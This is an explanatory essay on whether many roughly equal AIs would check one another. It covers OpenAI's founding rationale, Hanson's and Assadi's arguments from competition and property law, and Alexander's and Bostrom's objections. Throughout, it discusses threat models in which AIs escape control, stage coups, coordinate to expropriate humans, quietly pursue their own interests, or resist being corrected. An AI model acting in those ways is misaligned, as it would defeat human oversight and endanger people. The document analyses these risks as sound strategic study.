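# Distributed AI as a balance of power: would many roughly equal AIs check each other?

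## What OpenAI's founders claimed in 2015

The balance-of-power argument for distributed AI holds that people are safer with many AIs of roughly equal strength, controlled by many people, than with one AI that is far ahead of the rest. In politics, a balance of power is a state in which no actor can dominate, because the others could together resist it. OpenAI's founders made this argument when they launched the lab as a nonprofit in December 2015. The economist Robin Hanson has defended a stronger version, and critics of the argument include the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

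That same month the technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed OpenAI's two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, for the online magazine Backchannel. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and that everyone would be able to use it. Levy asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?", referring to the villain of the Austin Powers films.

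Musk called the question excellent and said the founders had debated it quite a bit. Altman answered that people are safe from a Dr. Evil because most people are good and "the collective force of humanity" contains the rest. He expected "many, many AIs" to contain "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. The danger, he said, was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because there would be "nothing to counteract it" if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Alexander reproduced the exchange at length in *Should AI Be Open?*, a reply to OpenAI published on Slate Star Codex within days of the launch.

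### The fear of Google

The single AI the founders had in mind was Google's. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

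Altman's first plan was less distributed than what he later described. In June 2015 he proposed to build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Musk and Altman, would decide how to use it when the proper use was not obvious. In November he added that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

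Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman traded drafts of the opening paragraphs. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published statement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which published the text on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give that wording, but the copy now on the website of OpenAI (2015) lacks the word "safely". By including that word, the founders allowed that safety might limit how far AI should spread.

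Musk gave his fullest account in an interview with Altman, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (September 2016). He spoke of the "democratization of AI technology", meaning that no one company or small group would control advanced AI. He worried that even if the owner meant well, a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal the system. He called democratization the best available option, and said he was predicting more than prescribing.

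### The argument step by step

Put in order, the founders' remarks come to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people are good, or at least mean no serious harm.
2. AIs will serve the people who use them, so most AIs will serve people who mean no serious harm.
3. The AIs will be of comparable strength.
4. Among AIs of comparable strength, defence by the many can contain attack by the few.
5. A single dominant AI has no such counterweight.
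6. Therefore many comparable AIs in many hands are safer than a single dominant one.

Premise 2 assumes that an AI will do what a particular person wants, since otherwise it could not be an extension of that person's will. How to build AI systems that do what their designers intend is known as the control problem, and it is unsolved. Musk hedged on this point, telling Levy that it would be good to tie AI to individual human will "to the degree that you can".

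Altman left premise 3 unstated, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, stated it in March 2016. A fact checker for Wired had asked whether OpenAI thought that putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman drafted a reply saying that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he would not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the draft.

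Premise 4 rests on a loose analogy with human society. One criminal is about as strong as one law-abiding neighbour, and most crimes do limited damage before somebody responds. Neither has to be true of AI. Well-meaning users are little help against an attack that spreads faster than they can respond, and a well-meaning majority does not guarantee safety if AI makes some attacks much easier than defending against them.

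Altman also said that many AIs restraining bad actors was "far more likely" than one AI towering over everything. That forecast by itself gives OpenAI no reason to act, because if it is right, there will be many comparable AIs whether or not OpenAI gives its work away. If it is wrong, giving the work away has to create the equality that premise 3 assumes, which is much harder.

Whether many AIs could check each other depends partly on how fast AI progresses. A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking, and a hard takeoff is a jump from weak AI to superintelligence too quick for others to catch up or respond. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has started building a ring around the sun by February 1. After such a jump, the first AI has no equals. Slower progress gives rivals time to catch up, which makes it more plausible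 that we get a multipolar world, one with several independent centres of power and none of them dominant.

### Three claims in one answer

Altman's reply to Levy treats three claims as one, though they need different support. The misuse claim is that many AIs, held by many people, will contain the few people who use AI to do harm. Levy had asked about this, since his Dr. Evil is a person using AI as a tool. Altman's remark about good people and occasional bad actors was his answer. The misuse claim depends on all of the first four premises.

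The control claim is that many comparable AIs will restrain one that escapes human control. The only support for it in the reply is Altman's remark about a single AI that "goes off the rails". He said that nothing would counteract such an AI if it were the only one, and left Levy to infer that other AIs would counteract it if they existed. Most people being good doesn't support that inference, because people's goodness shapes what AIs do only while the AIs obey them. The control claim instead requires most of the other AIs to stay under human control when one escapes.

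In 2016 Musk told Altman that his main concern was people using AI badly, not an AI that developed a will of its own "right off the bat". His remedy for the control problem was a fast connection between brain and computer, through which people would merge with AI. If anyone who wanted the connection could have it, he said, nobody would need to fear an AI dictator, "because we are the AI, collectively". This proposal would remove the separate AI rather than rely on separate AIs to police one another, so it gives no reason to think that they would.

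The monopoly claim is that wide access to AI stops one person, company or state from gaining overwhelming power. It is by far the best documented of the founders' claims. Altman told Levy that OpenAI's work would be useable by everyone "instead of useable by, say, just Google". In April 2016 Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". The claim depends on rivals having equal strength, but not on their being good, since selfish rivals of equal strength also block each other.

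One of these claims can be true even if another is false. If every household could use AI to design a dangerous virus, no company would have a monopoly on that power, but the misuse claim would be false.

### Open, widespread and equal

The founders spoke of AI as open, broadly distributed and evenly distributed, often together. Openness means publishing the code, methods or trained models so that others can use them. With an open-weight model, for instance, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers the model has learned. Broad distribution means only that many people can use AI. Millions may use a chatbot whose owner publishes nothing and can cut off their access at any time. Even distribution concerns relative strength, and two secretive companies can be equally strong while the public has no access. How close today's leading companies are in strength is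 therefore a separate question from how open they are.

Publishing code does not give everyone equal computing power. If two people download the same model, the one with a data centre can run many more copies than the one with a laptop, or train a better model. Altman's terms did nothing to close this gap. He told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result, so Google could combine whatever OpenAI published with its own research and machines without sharing what it made.

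The founders had some reason to think that ideas would matter more than computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk in February 2016 that progress in AI depended on key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive clusters of computers, though well worth getting, "play a less important role". On that view, publishing research does a lot to put AI developers on an equal footing, because it spreads the ideas that are in short supply.

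OpenAI's own history suggests that ideas alone were not enough to compete. In September 2016, Altman was already relaying terms from Microsoft under which OpenAI would get $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The founders later decided that they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums, according to Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told a court that the 2019 for-profit entity was critical to buying computing power and staying competitive with DeepMind, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026). If a laboratory with some of the world's best researchers needed this money and computing power to keep up, a stranger who only downloads its code has little hope of doing so.

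The founders also did not commit to staying open permanently. Sutskever had told the others in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and Brockman's draft for Wired promised to give away "all the benefits" of the research while holding back technology that might be dangerous. A later OpenAI mission page likewise promised to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI, as widely and evenly as possible. This promise differs from the one in the launch statement, because people who receive the benefits of an AI, such as cheap medicine or money, may be much better off but still have no AI of their own to use against whoever controls that one.

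### The founders in court

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, he said, would not have minded AI wiping out humanity as long as the AI survived. "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit," he said, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

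Altman applied the same principle to Musk. He testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, also reported his account of the co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. Altman said Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

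Each man was trying to win a lawsuit, so his testimony is weaker evidence of what the founders thought in 2015 than the emails they wrote at the time. Still, both men described a fear of one company or one person having sole control. The idea that many AIs would restrain a bad one barely comes up in the reported testimony.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued in his opening statement, which was not testimony, that there was no record of any promise to Musk to open-source everything. The emails partly support him, since the founders had discussed from the start what to release and what to withhold. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that Musk had sued too late and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not rule on the founders' rationale.

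## Robin Hanson's case: competition and law restrain AIs

OpenAI's founders counted on good users outnumbering bad ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that people and AIs will be about as self-interested as firms and armies are now, and expects rivals and the law to keep them in check anyway. If he is right, an AI that stopped obeying its owner would still face competitors and punishment, which gives the control claim the support it lacked in Altman's answer to Levy.

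### Harm through roles

Hanson's (2022) argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* starts from the claim that people today help and harm each other mostly in roles, such as employer, landlord, supplier, politician or soldier. He expects that as AIs replace people in these roles, the AIs will do most of their helping and harming there too.

Competition limits the harm that anyone can do in a role. An employer can't exploit workers much if they can leave for another employer, and each army has to take into account the other armies that might oppose it. An AI landlord may be smarter than its tenants, but it will have AI competitors, and the tenants will have AI advisers. Hanson argues that AI therefore makes this kind of harm worse only if it makes competition much less effective.

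He doesn't think a gap in intelligence is enough to do that. In his view, firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and people don't seem much worse off for having let them take over many roles. He made a similar point about propaganda in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette. Teams of advertisers have outmatched individuals for decades. If anything protects people, it is that they hear many competing persuaders and trust other teams to advise them.

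Firms and governments consist of people, though, and they need workers, customers and taxpayers, so a firm that ruined everyone it dealt with would fail. AIs that could do all the work might not need people in this way. The advisers also help only if they serve the people they advise, so Hanson's argument still depends on many AIs doing roughly what their users want.

### The taxi scheduler and the coup

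Hanson used two cases to test the fear of losing control of AIs. In the first, a taxi firm uses an AI to do its scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. The firm could do this without solving the control problem in general, as long as it could see the failure and had another supplier.

That works for failures that people can see. A scheduler that served passengers well while quietly favouring its own interests could last much longer. In Quillette, Hanson discussed this as a problem of "agency rents", the gains an agent can take for itself because its employer can't see exactly what it is doing. Owners would have to offer AIs incentives to limit such behaviour, as they now do with human managers. Some people fear that these rents would grow with the intelligence gap between AIs and humans, but Hanson answered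 that the economics literature so far doesn't support this. However, that literature is about human agents and employers, who differ in intelligence far less than a person and a superintelligence would.

In Hanson's second case, an AI that runs a whole firm stops answering to its investors, or an AI that runs an army stops answering to its government. He granted that it might do substantial damage before the owners "bled it dry" by cutting off outside supplies. But he argued that people have long experience of managers and generals who turn on those they serve. The usual precautions mostly work, and where they fail, the owners bear most of the loss. "You try to keep your firm under control, and I try to keep mine," he wrote. He saw no reason to fear an AI coup much more than a human one. Where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with cars, planes and nuclear plants, he would make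 owners liable and have them carry insurance.

The firm is a better example than the army. Neighbouring countries have good reason to care who commands an army, and a human coup leader needs obedient soldiers, while an AI in direct control of weapons might not. Insurance is also limited, because it only works if someone can pay the claim and someone survives to make it. Outsiders can withstand a coup if their combined strength exceeds that of whoever has seized power. Hanson thinks it would, because he expects no AI to be far ahead of the others.

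### Why he expects AIs to stay close

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" to the extent that it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He argued that innovation is often lumpy in a narrow field but rarely in a broad one, because the jumps in many narrow fields add up to smoother progress overall. A new kind of battery, for example, may transform batteries but make only a modest difference to energy as a whole. Mental tasks are a broader category than energy or transport, so a breakthrough that put one team far ahead in all mental tasks would be bigger than any in the history of energy or transport.

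Hanson's main opponent here is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pictured a hard takeoff, or "foom", after which a single AI could overpower everyone. Hanson saw nothing like it in the history of tools, computers or machine learning, and noted in 2022 that the leading systems were fairly close in ability. Yudkowsky alternatively proposed that rival AIs would all merge into one, which Hanson also thought quite implausible.

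Progress can be fast without being lumpy. Hanson wrote that even the industrial revolution had few single inventions that changed everything at once. In a later recap, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected an economic transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. He put this "sometime in the next few centuries", and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he placed human-level AI at least a century away. AI has advanced much faster than those dates suggest. This weakens his case for waiting to deal with problems until they appear, because fast progress leaves less time between the first sign of a problem and the next, stronger system. It doesn't refute his case for rough equality, since many companies can advance quickly together.

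A single AI could also come to dominate if it were more efficient for one system to do everything. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) compares this idea with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry and the monopolists would then merge. Hanson wrote that most scholars now think unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise, it is more efficient for the firm to buy and stay smaller.

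The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that AI would develop in a similar way, as many narrow services from separate suppliers. A service that translates text or tests software has a task too small to give it any reason to take over the world. Hanson quoted several critics of the idea. Rohin Shah argued that systems trained to do a whole job usually beat systems assembled from parts, so a single general agent would outperform the services once somebody could build one. Peter McCluskey found Drexler only mildly persuasive and pointed out that software developers' usual preference for separate modules seemed to matter less in machine learning. Hanson replied that the critics were repeating an old mistake by overestimating how easy it is to build huge firms and huge unstructured programs.

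Shah's prediction about the breadth of single systems has held up better. A single model can now write code, answer history questions and summarise books. But several competing companies sell such models, so general systems have not by themselves led to a single owner. Hanson's argument depends more on the number of strong rivals staying high than on each AI staying narrow.

### Why strong AIs would keep the law

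Hanson accepted that a group of strong AIs could join together to rob everyone else, and competition doesn't explain why they wouldn't. Any coalition that believes it has a temporary majority of force might try. He pointed out that working adults today could kill all retired people and take their property.

In reply to the common objection that the workers hold back because they care about the retired, and that AIs might not, Hanson said that economists don't see altruism as the main reason. People mostly keep the law because they fear punishment and disapproval. Anyone who starts a seizure also has to fear that it will make later ones easier, and that they will be the next victim. This reasoning applies to anyone with something to lose, whether or not they care about others.

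Hanson has held this view since at least 2009, when, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he wrote the post "Prefer Law to Values". In it, he compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little labour to offer and need a country where the inhabitants respect property, whatever else they value. He thought people could live comfortably on their savings in a world run by robots if the robots used the same law to keep peace with humans as they used among themselves.

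In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson wrote that strangers with different values live in peace through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which need only enough shared understanding for each side to know what to expect from the other. He argued that peace depends much more on making commitments and monitoring important actions than on empathy. He therefore recommended that humans and AIs live among each other and use the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

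Hanson promises safety of life and property, but not human control. In the 2023 essay he accepted that AIs might gradually grow wealthier relative to humans, and that humans might "no longer be at the center of running our civilization". The founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, so they would have seen this outcome as a failure even if nobody broke a law.

### If AIs hold most of the force

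The philosopher Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, objected that Hanson assumes too readily that the legal and social incentives that protect people now would also bind AIs that hold most of the "hard power". He also thought that even if companies train AIs to fit into the human economy, Hanson is too quick to conclude that the AIs will have human-like values. The first objection is more damaging, because Hanson's argument from law is meant to work whatever AIs value.

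In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) similarly worried that people will keep their civil liberties after artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives only if whoever controls it allows them to. A personal AI for everyone might help people protect their interests, but Dickens thought this would not happen automatically.

In earlier work on the problem of force, the researcher Katja Grace described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. The commitment breaks only if members holding most of the group's power change sides at about the same time. That is hard to arrange because the plotters must approach many others without being reported. Compassion and conformity may also hold people back, and AIs might lack both, but the difficulty of plotting doesn't depend on human nature.

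On this account, the number of strong AIs matters more than the weakness of humans. Three AIs that together have as much power as everyone else can plot far more easily than millions can, but a plot among very many strong AIs is about as hard to organise as one among people. Grace worried most about a clean dividing line between humans and AIs. If everyone can see that only humans will be victims, each AI can guess which side the others will take and need not fear that it will be next. She therefore preferred a wide mixture of AIs and human-AI hybrids under one law.

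Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, developed the same idea using Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi allowed that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thought they had a bigger reason not to rob them: it would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy. AIs that robbed humans would take the same risk. Each AI would wonder whether it was next, and all of them would find less to buy as others stopped working and investing.

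An AI has this reason for restraint only if it owns something. Assadi therefore proposed giving AIs wages and property rights, which they don't have today. Hanson had also warned against enslaving AIs that might resent it. Under Assadi's scheme, even an AI that wanted only paperclips might rather earn money to buy them than risk a revolution.

Assadi named three ways in which the restraint could fail:

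- **One AI becomes stronger than everyone else together.** It then has no other AIs to fear and needs nobody else's economy. This could happen if AI research by AIs fed on itself, which depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Above one, progress accelerates. Assadi thought the recent figure about as likely as not to be above one, but put the chance of such an explosion at only 5–10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all their new data themselves.
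- **AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property law.** Assadi expected them to coordinate better than people but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties fail to agree when they have reason to hide their strength or can't bind themselves to keep a promise later.
- **AIs respect each other's property but not that of humans.** Assadi replied that parties of very unequal skill usually coexist under a shared legal system, as Amazon does with a man selling ice cream on a beach.

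Historical cases make the third possibility more plausible than the ice cream seller example suggests. Assadi conceded that taking everything probably benefited the British when they colonised Tasmania. He argued that expelling the Cherokees and other Native American tribes from their lands also harmed the United States considerably, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers. But the settlers' own property stayed secure. They robbed a clearly separate group without starting to rob each other, and Grace feared that AIs might do the same.

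Assadi concluded that expropriation is most likely if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs meets humanity suddenly, and least likely if many kinds of AI join mixed organisations over time. His defence of law therefore depends on progress being slow enough, as Hanson's does, and on AIs not seeing themselves as one side. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay compared AIs to clever people, who could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't think of themselves as a group. But rival AIs can block each other's bids for power and still leave people with nothing, and another commenter replied that a world of divided AIs may turn out much the same for humans if the AIs are not aligned with people.

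### Ramez Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, made a related case in July 2026 that is closer to the founders' own. In *two ai futures to choose from*, he contrasted a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" one, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. He used "singleton" for a single AI, whereas Bostrom's original term covers any world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. Naam put the burden of proof on those who favour the single AI, arguing that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history.

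He returned to the subject in a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). According to his interviewers, he sees no natural monopoly in frontier AI because language models lack the network effects that protect an operating system. People stay with an operating system partly because so many programs run on it, but they can put the same question to a different chatbot. Naam said that competition among several companies with closed models was already "substantially better" than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models add to the benefit.

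When customers can switch easily, a company has trouble keeping them, but it can still pull ahead in capability. A company with a much stronger model could use it privately instead of selling it. Naam's point is therefore better evidence against a monopoly of the market than against a monopoly of power. To rule out a monopoly of power, he would also need something like Hanson's claim that progress is rarely lumpy.

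Naam argued that wide access to AI is the best available way to help defenders secure their own sites. Anyone who runs a website or a water plant may face attackers who use AI, and a rule that reserves the best models for a few approved users can leave most of these people without help. He accepted that open models will do some damage, as every technology has, but thought that the proposed restrictions risk totalitarianism. A reader of his July post objected that variety is not good in itself, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

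Naam also wants AI developers to use their AIs to check one another's. He said he would change his mind about plural AI if he believed that a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition is stricter than Hanson's. Hanson accepts that an AI might seize an army, but he expects the rest of the world to be strong enough to survive it.

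## Why Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom objected

Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom doubted that the rest of the world could stop a dangerous AI. People might have too little time to respond, or the AIs they relied on might have the same fault. Both men also worried that publishing AI research would make a dangerous AI more likely, because the least careful developers would have the same designs as the most careful.

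### The Model T bomb

Alexander's reply to OpenAI on Slate Star Codex opens with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1920, some elites worry that the first nation to get an atomic bomb will rule the world. They fund their own research and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which one country could monopolise. Their physicists then find a design that needs no uranium and can be built by anyone from the parts of a Model T engine. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The elites declare that the threat of monopoly is over and send instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

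The analogy doesn't require anyone to be evil. Altman had told Levy that most people are good, but good people can make mistakes. The analogy is unfair to the founders in one way, because they expected AIs to restrain one another, and a bomb can't protect anyone from another bomb. It applies to AI only if the first badly built system does irreversible damage before the others can act, which Alexander gave separate reasons to expect.

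### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil was the wrong one. He wrote that if Dr. Evil could use a superintelligent AI, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have managed to control the first superintelligence.

He imagined a race between two other researchers instead. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first.

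Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the smartest researchers would all join Dr. Good, making the race unfair. The team could then discover the principles of AI first and hold off on building a superintelligence until it was safe. But if the team publishes what it finds, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it on a supercomputer at once. Alexander concluded that open research lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

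Hibbard (2016), a computer scientist, asked in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* how we know that Dr. Good really is good. He wanted public pressure against all large secret AI projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need more computing power than most institutions have, so a secret project would be hard to hide and governments could stop it. This would restrain careless individuals, but a government could still run a careless project itself.

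Hibbard also disagreed with the founders that there would be many similar AIs. He expected a few large ones, because intelligence earns money, which buys more intelligence. He therefore defended openness as a way for the public to watch the leading AIs, not as a way to give everyone an equal one.

### Fast or slow, easy or difficult

Alexander's conclusion depends on how quickly AI passes the human level and how hard it is to control. His essay discusses some combinations more fully than others:

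| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Many AIs are about equally advanced. The main worry is who controls them, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. | Alexander says little about this case. He expects slow progress to give people time to adjust AIs until they cooperate. |
| **Hard takeoff** | Dr. Evil is a real danger, so OpenAI shouldn't give him its research. | Superhuman AIs escape control and may destroy humanity. Publishing the research removes the time for testing. |

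Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan suits a world where progress is slow and control is easy. In the original December 2015 text of his Slate Star Codex essay, he wrote that he thought we live in a world where AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very hard to control without preparation. The current text leaves this as a question.

Alexander's main evidence for a hard takeoff was evolution. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but hominids took only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that human intelligence is now limited mostly by practical constraints, such as the size of head that fits through the birth canal. Computers don't have that constraint, so researchers who built an AI as intelligent as a cow might reach superintelligence mainly by making the system bigger.

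A commenter objected that blue whales have enormous brains but no space programme. Evolution is also weak evidence about a race between laboratories, because it shows that one species can leave the others far behind, but not that one group within a species will leave the other groups behind. Hanson's argument that progress is rarely lumpy is about gaps between groups.

Alexander made a less extreme version of the argument in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, after working on *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. He wrote that the best open-source AIs were a year or two behind the leading companies' systems. In the scenario, AIs that do AI research take about that long to bring about superintelligence. So when the companies' AIs pass the human level, the open-source ones are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025 and can't check a superintelligence.

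On this version of the argument, a takeoff defeats a balance of power if it is short compared with the time by which rivals lag, even if it takes longer than a month. The argument is strong against relying on open models that are far behind, but weaker against relying on a rival company that is only a few weeks behind.

### Why control might be difficult

Alexander pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally directs a driver over a cliff, despite having a fairly simple task and years of testing. Google can fix the program, but a more powerful AI might resist being fixed. By analogy, he said, if aliens arrived and told us that they had created us and had meant us to eat our children, we wouldn't let them correct their mistake.

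A commenter called Daniel replied that researchers can test whether bugs get worse as AI gets smarter. If an AI as smart as a rat turned out to be full of unexpected bugs, open research would reveal the problem and give governments good reason to regulate the whole field.

Alexander answered that some failures may appear only above a certain level of intelligence. Evolution gave animals a sex drive, which led them to reproduce. This worked for flatworms, rats and monkeys, but stopped working when humans became smart enough to invent contraceptives, a failure that tests on rats would not have predicted.

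If AI fails in this way, slow progress helps less than it seems to, because each generation of AIs would pass its tests until one failed. Having many comparable AIs might not help either, because they would all reach the dangerous level at about the same time.

### Monopoly compared with extinction

Alexander considered monopoly a much smaller danger than extinction, and he responded to the fears the founders might have had. He argued that if one company dominated AI, others could still outcompete it, as Apple and Google did after Microsoft had dominated computing. He was not very worried about rich people getting better AIs, because software costs almost nothing to copy. He also thought that if a company became a quarter as powerful as the government, the government would probably notice and act.

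A company could escape this only if its AI outgrew the US military too quickly for anyone to respond. That would require a hard takeoff, and Alexander thought publishing the research would be unwise in that case anyway. He wrote that even Google secretly taking over the world would not be on the same scale as "human race likely destroyed". He added that the United States mostly did not press its advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

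Most people would agree that extinction is worse than rule by Google, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is and how much openness changes the odds. Alexander gave no figures for either. His reassurances also rely on a government that is able and willing to restrain companies, and they don't cover a government that controls the strongest AI itself. Hibbard doubted that governments could restrain companies, because AI's complexity makes it easy for the industry to capture its regulators.

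### The founders' private reply

The founders discussed Alexander's essay. On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after it appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to it. He warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the full exchange, a document from Musk's lawsuit. The version in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* omits Hassabis's name but includes the link.

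Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever's answer begins, "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario", which confirms he was replying to Alexander's essay. He summarised its argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

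Sutskever didn't dispute this. He replied that OpenAI should become less open over time, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the result. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published that part of the exchange while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

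This plan would keep the most dangerous research from Dr. Amoral, but it undermines the founders' public argument. Weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. If OpenAI shares its weak systems and keeps its strong ones, outsiders will no longer have comparable AI once AI is powerful enough to need checking.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noticed the same difficulty. He thought a laboratory might be able to publish early and stop later without much danger, since early discoveries would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI, and sharing advanced AI was meant to prevent a monopoly, one of the main reasons to be open.

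### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford, and Alexander had drawn on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom judged openness partly by its effect on the control problem, and he worried mainly that it would make the race to superintelligence closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

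He gave the example of a safety method that developers can finish only once the rest of the AI works, and that takes six more months to complete. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do this work, but one with a month's lead would lose the lead by stopping, and perhaps also the ability to influence what happens next.

With enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 41% with five rivals and 88% with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait.

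The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less effective. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could use the slower AI for a while, and spend that time improving the safety method or negotiating limits on unsafe AIs. In a close race, a developer who used it would fall behind.

This is the race Alexander described, but it can happen without a villain, because even Dr. Good may skip the tests if a less careful rival is a month behind. The argument assumes that a short lead matters a great deal. If AI improves slowly and a developer who is six months late loses only some sales, careful developers can wait. A long lead gives a developer time for safety work but doesn't ensure that the developer will do it, and the developer could also use that time to seize power, as the founders feared.

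Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, and he wanted outsiders to help check AI systems because developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities.

### Would the other AIs hem in a bad one?

Bostrom also examined the control argument for openness. In a close race, the argument goes, no AI is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together. If people lost control of one AI, the others, "presumably under human control", might restrain it. Bostrom found this argument "quite problematic".

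Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that they will serve people or stay under human control. Competition among powerful groups need not protect weaker ones. *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with other hominid species, and competition among modern humans did little to help those species survive. The comparison fits AIs that have already escaped control better than AIs in general, since the other hominids didn't design *Homo sapiens*.

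The other AIs may also have the same control flaw as the one that escapes, if they are all copies or slight modifications of one design. Ten AIs would then offer no more protection against that flaw than one. Openness makes a shared flaw more likely, because laboratories can reuse each other's code instead of writing their own. Openness may therefore increase the number of AIs while making them less useful as checks on each other.

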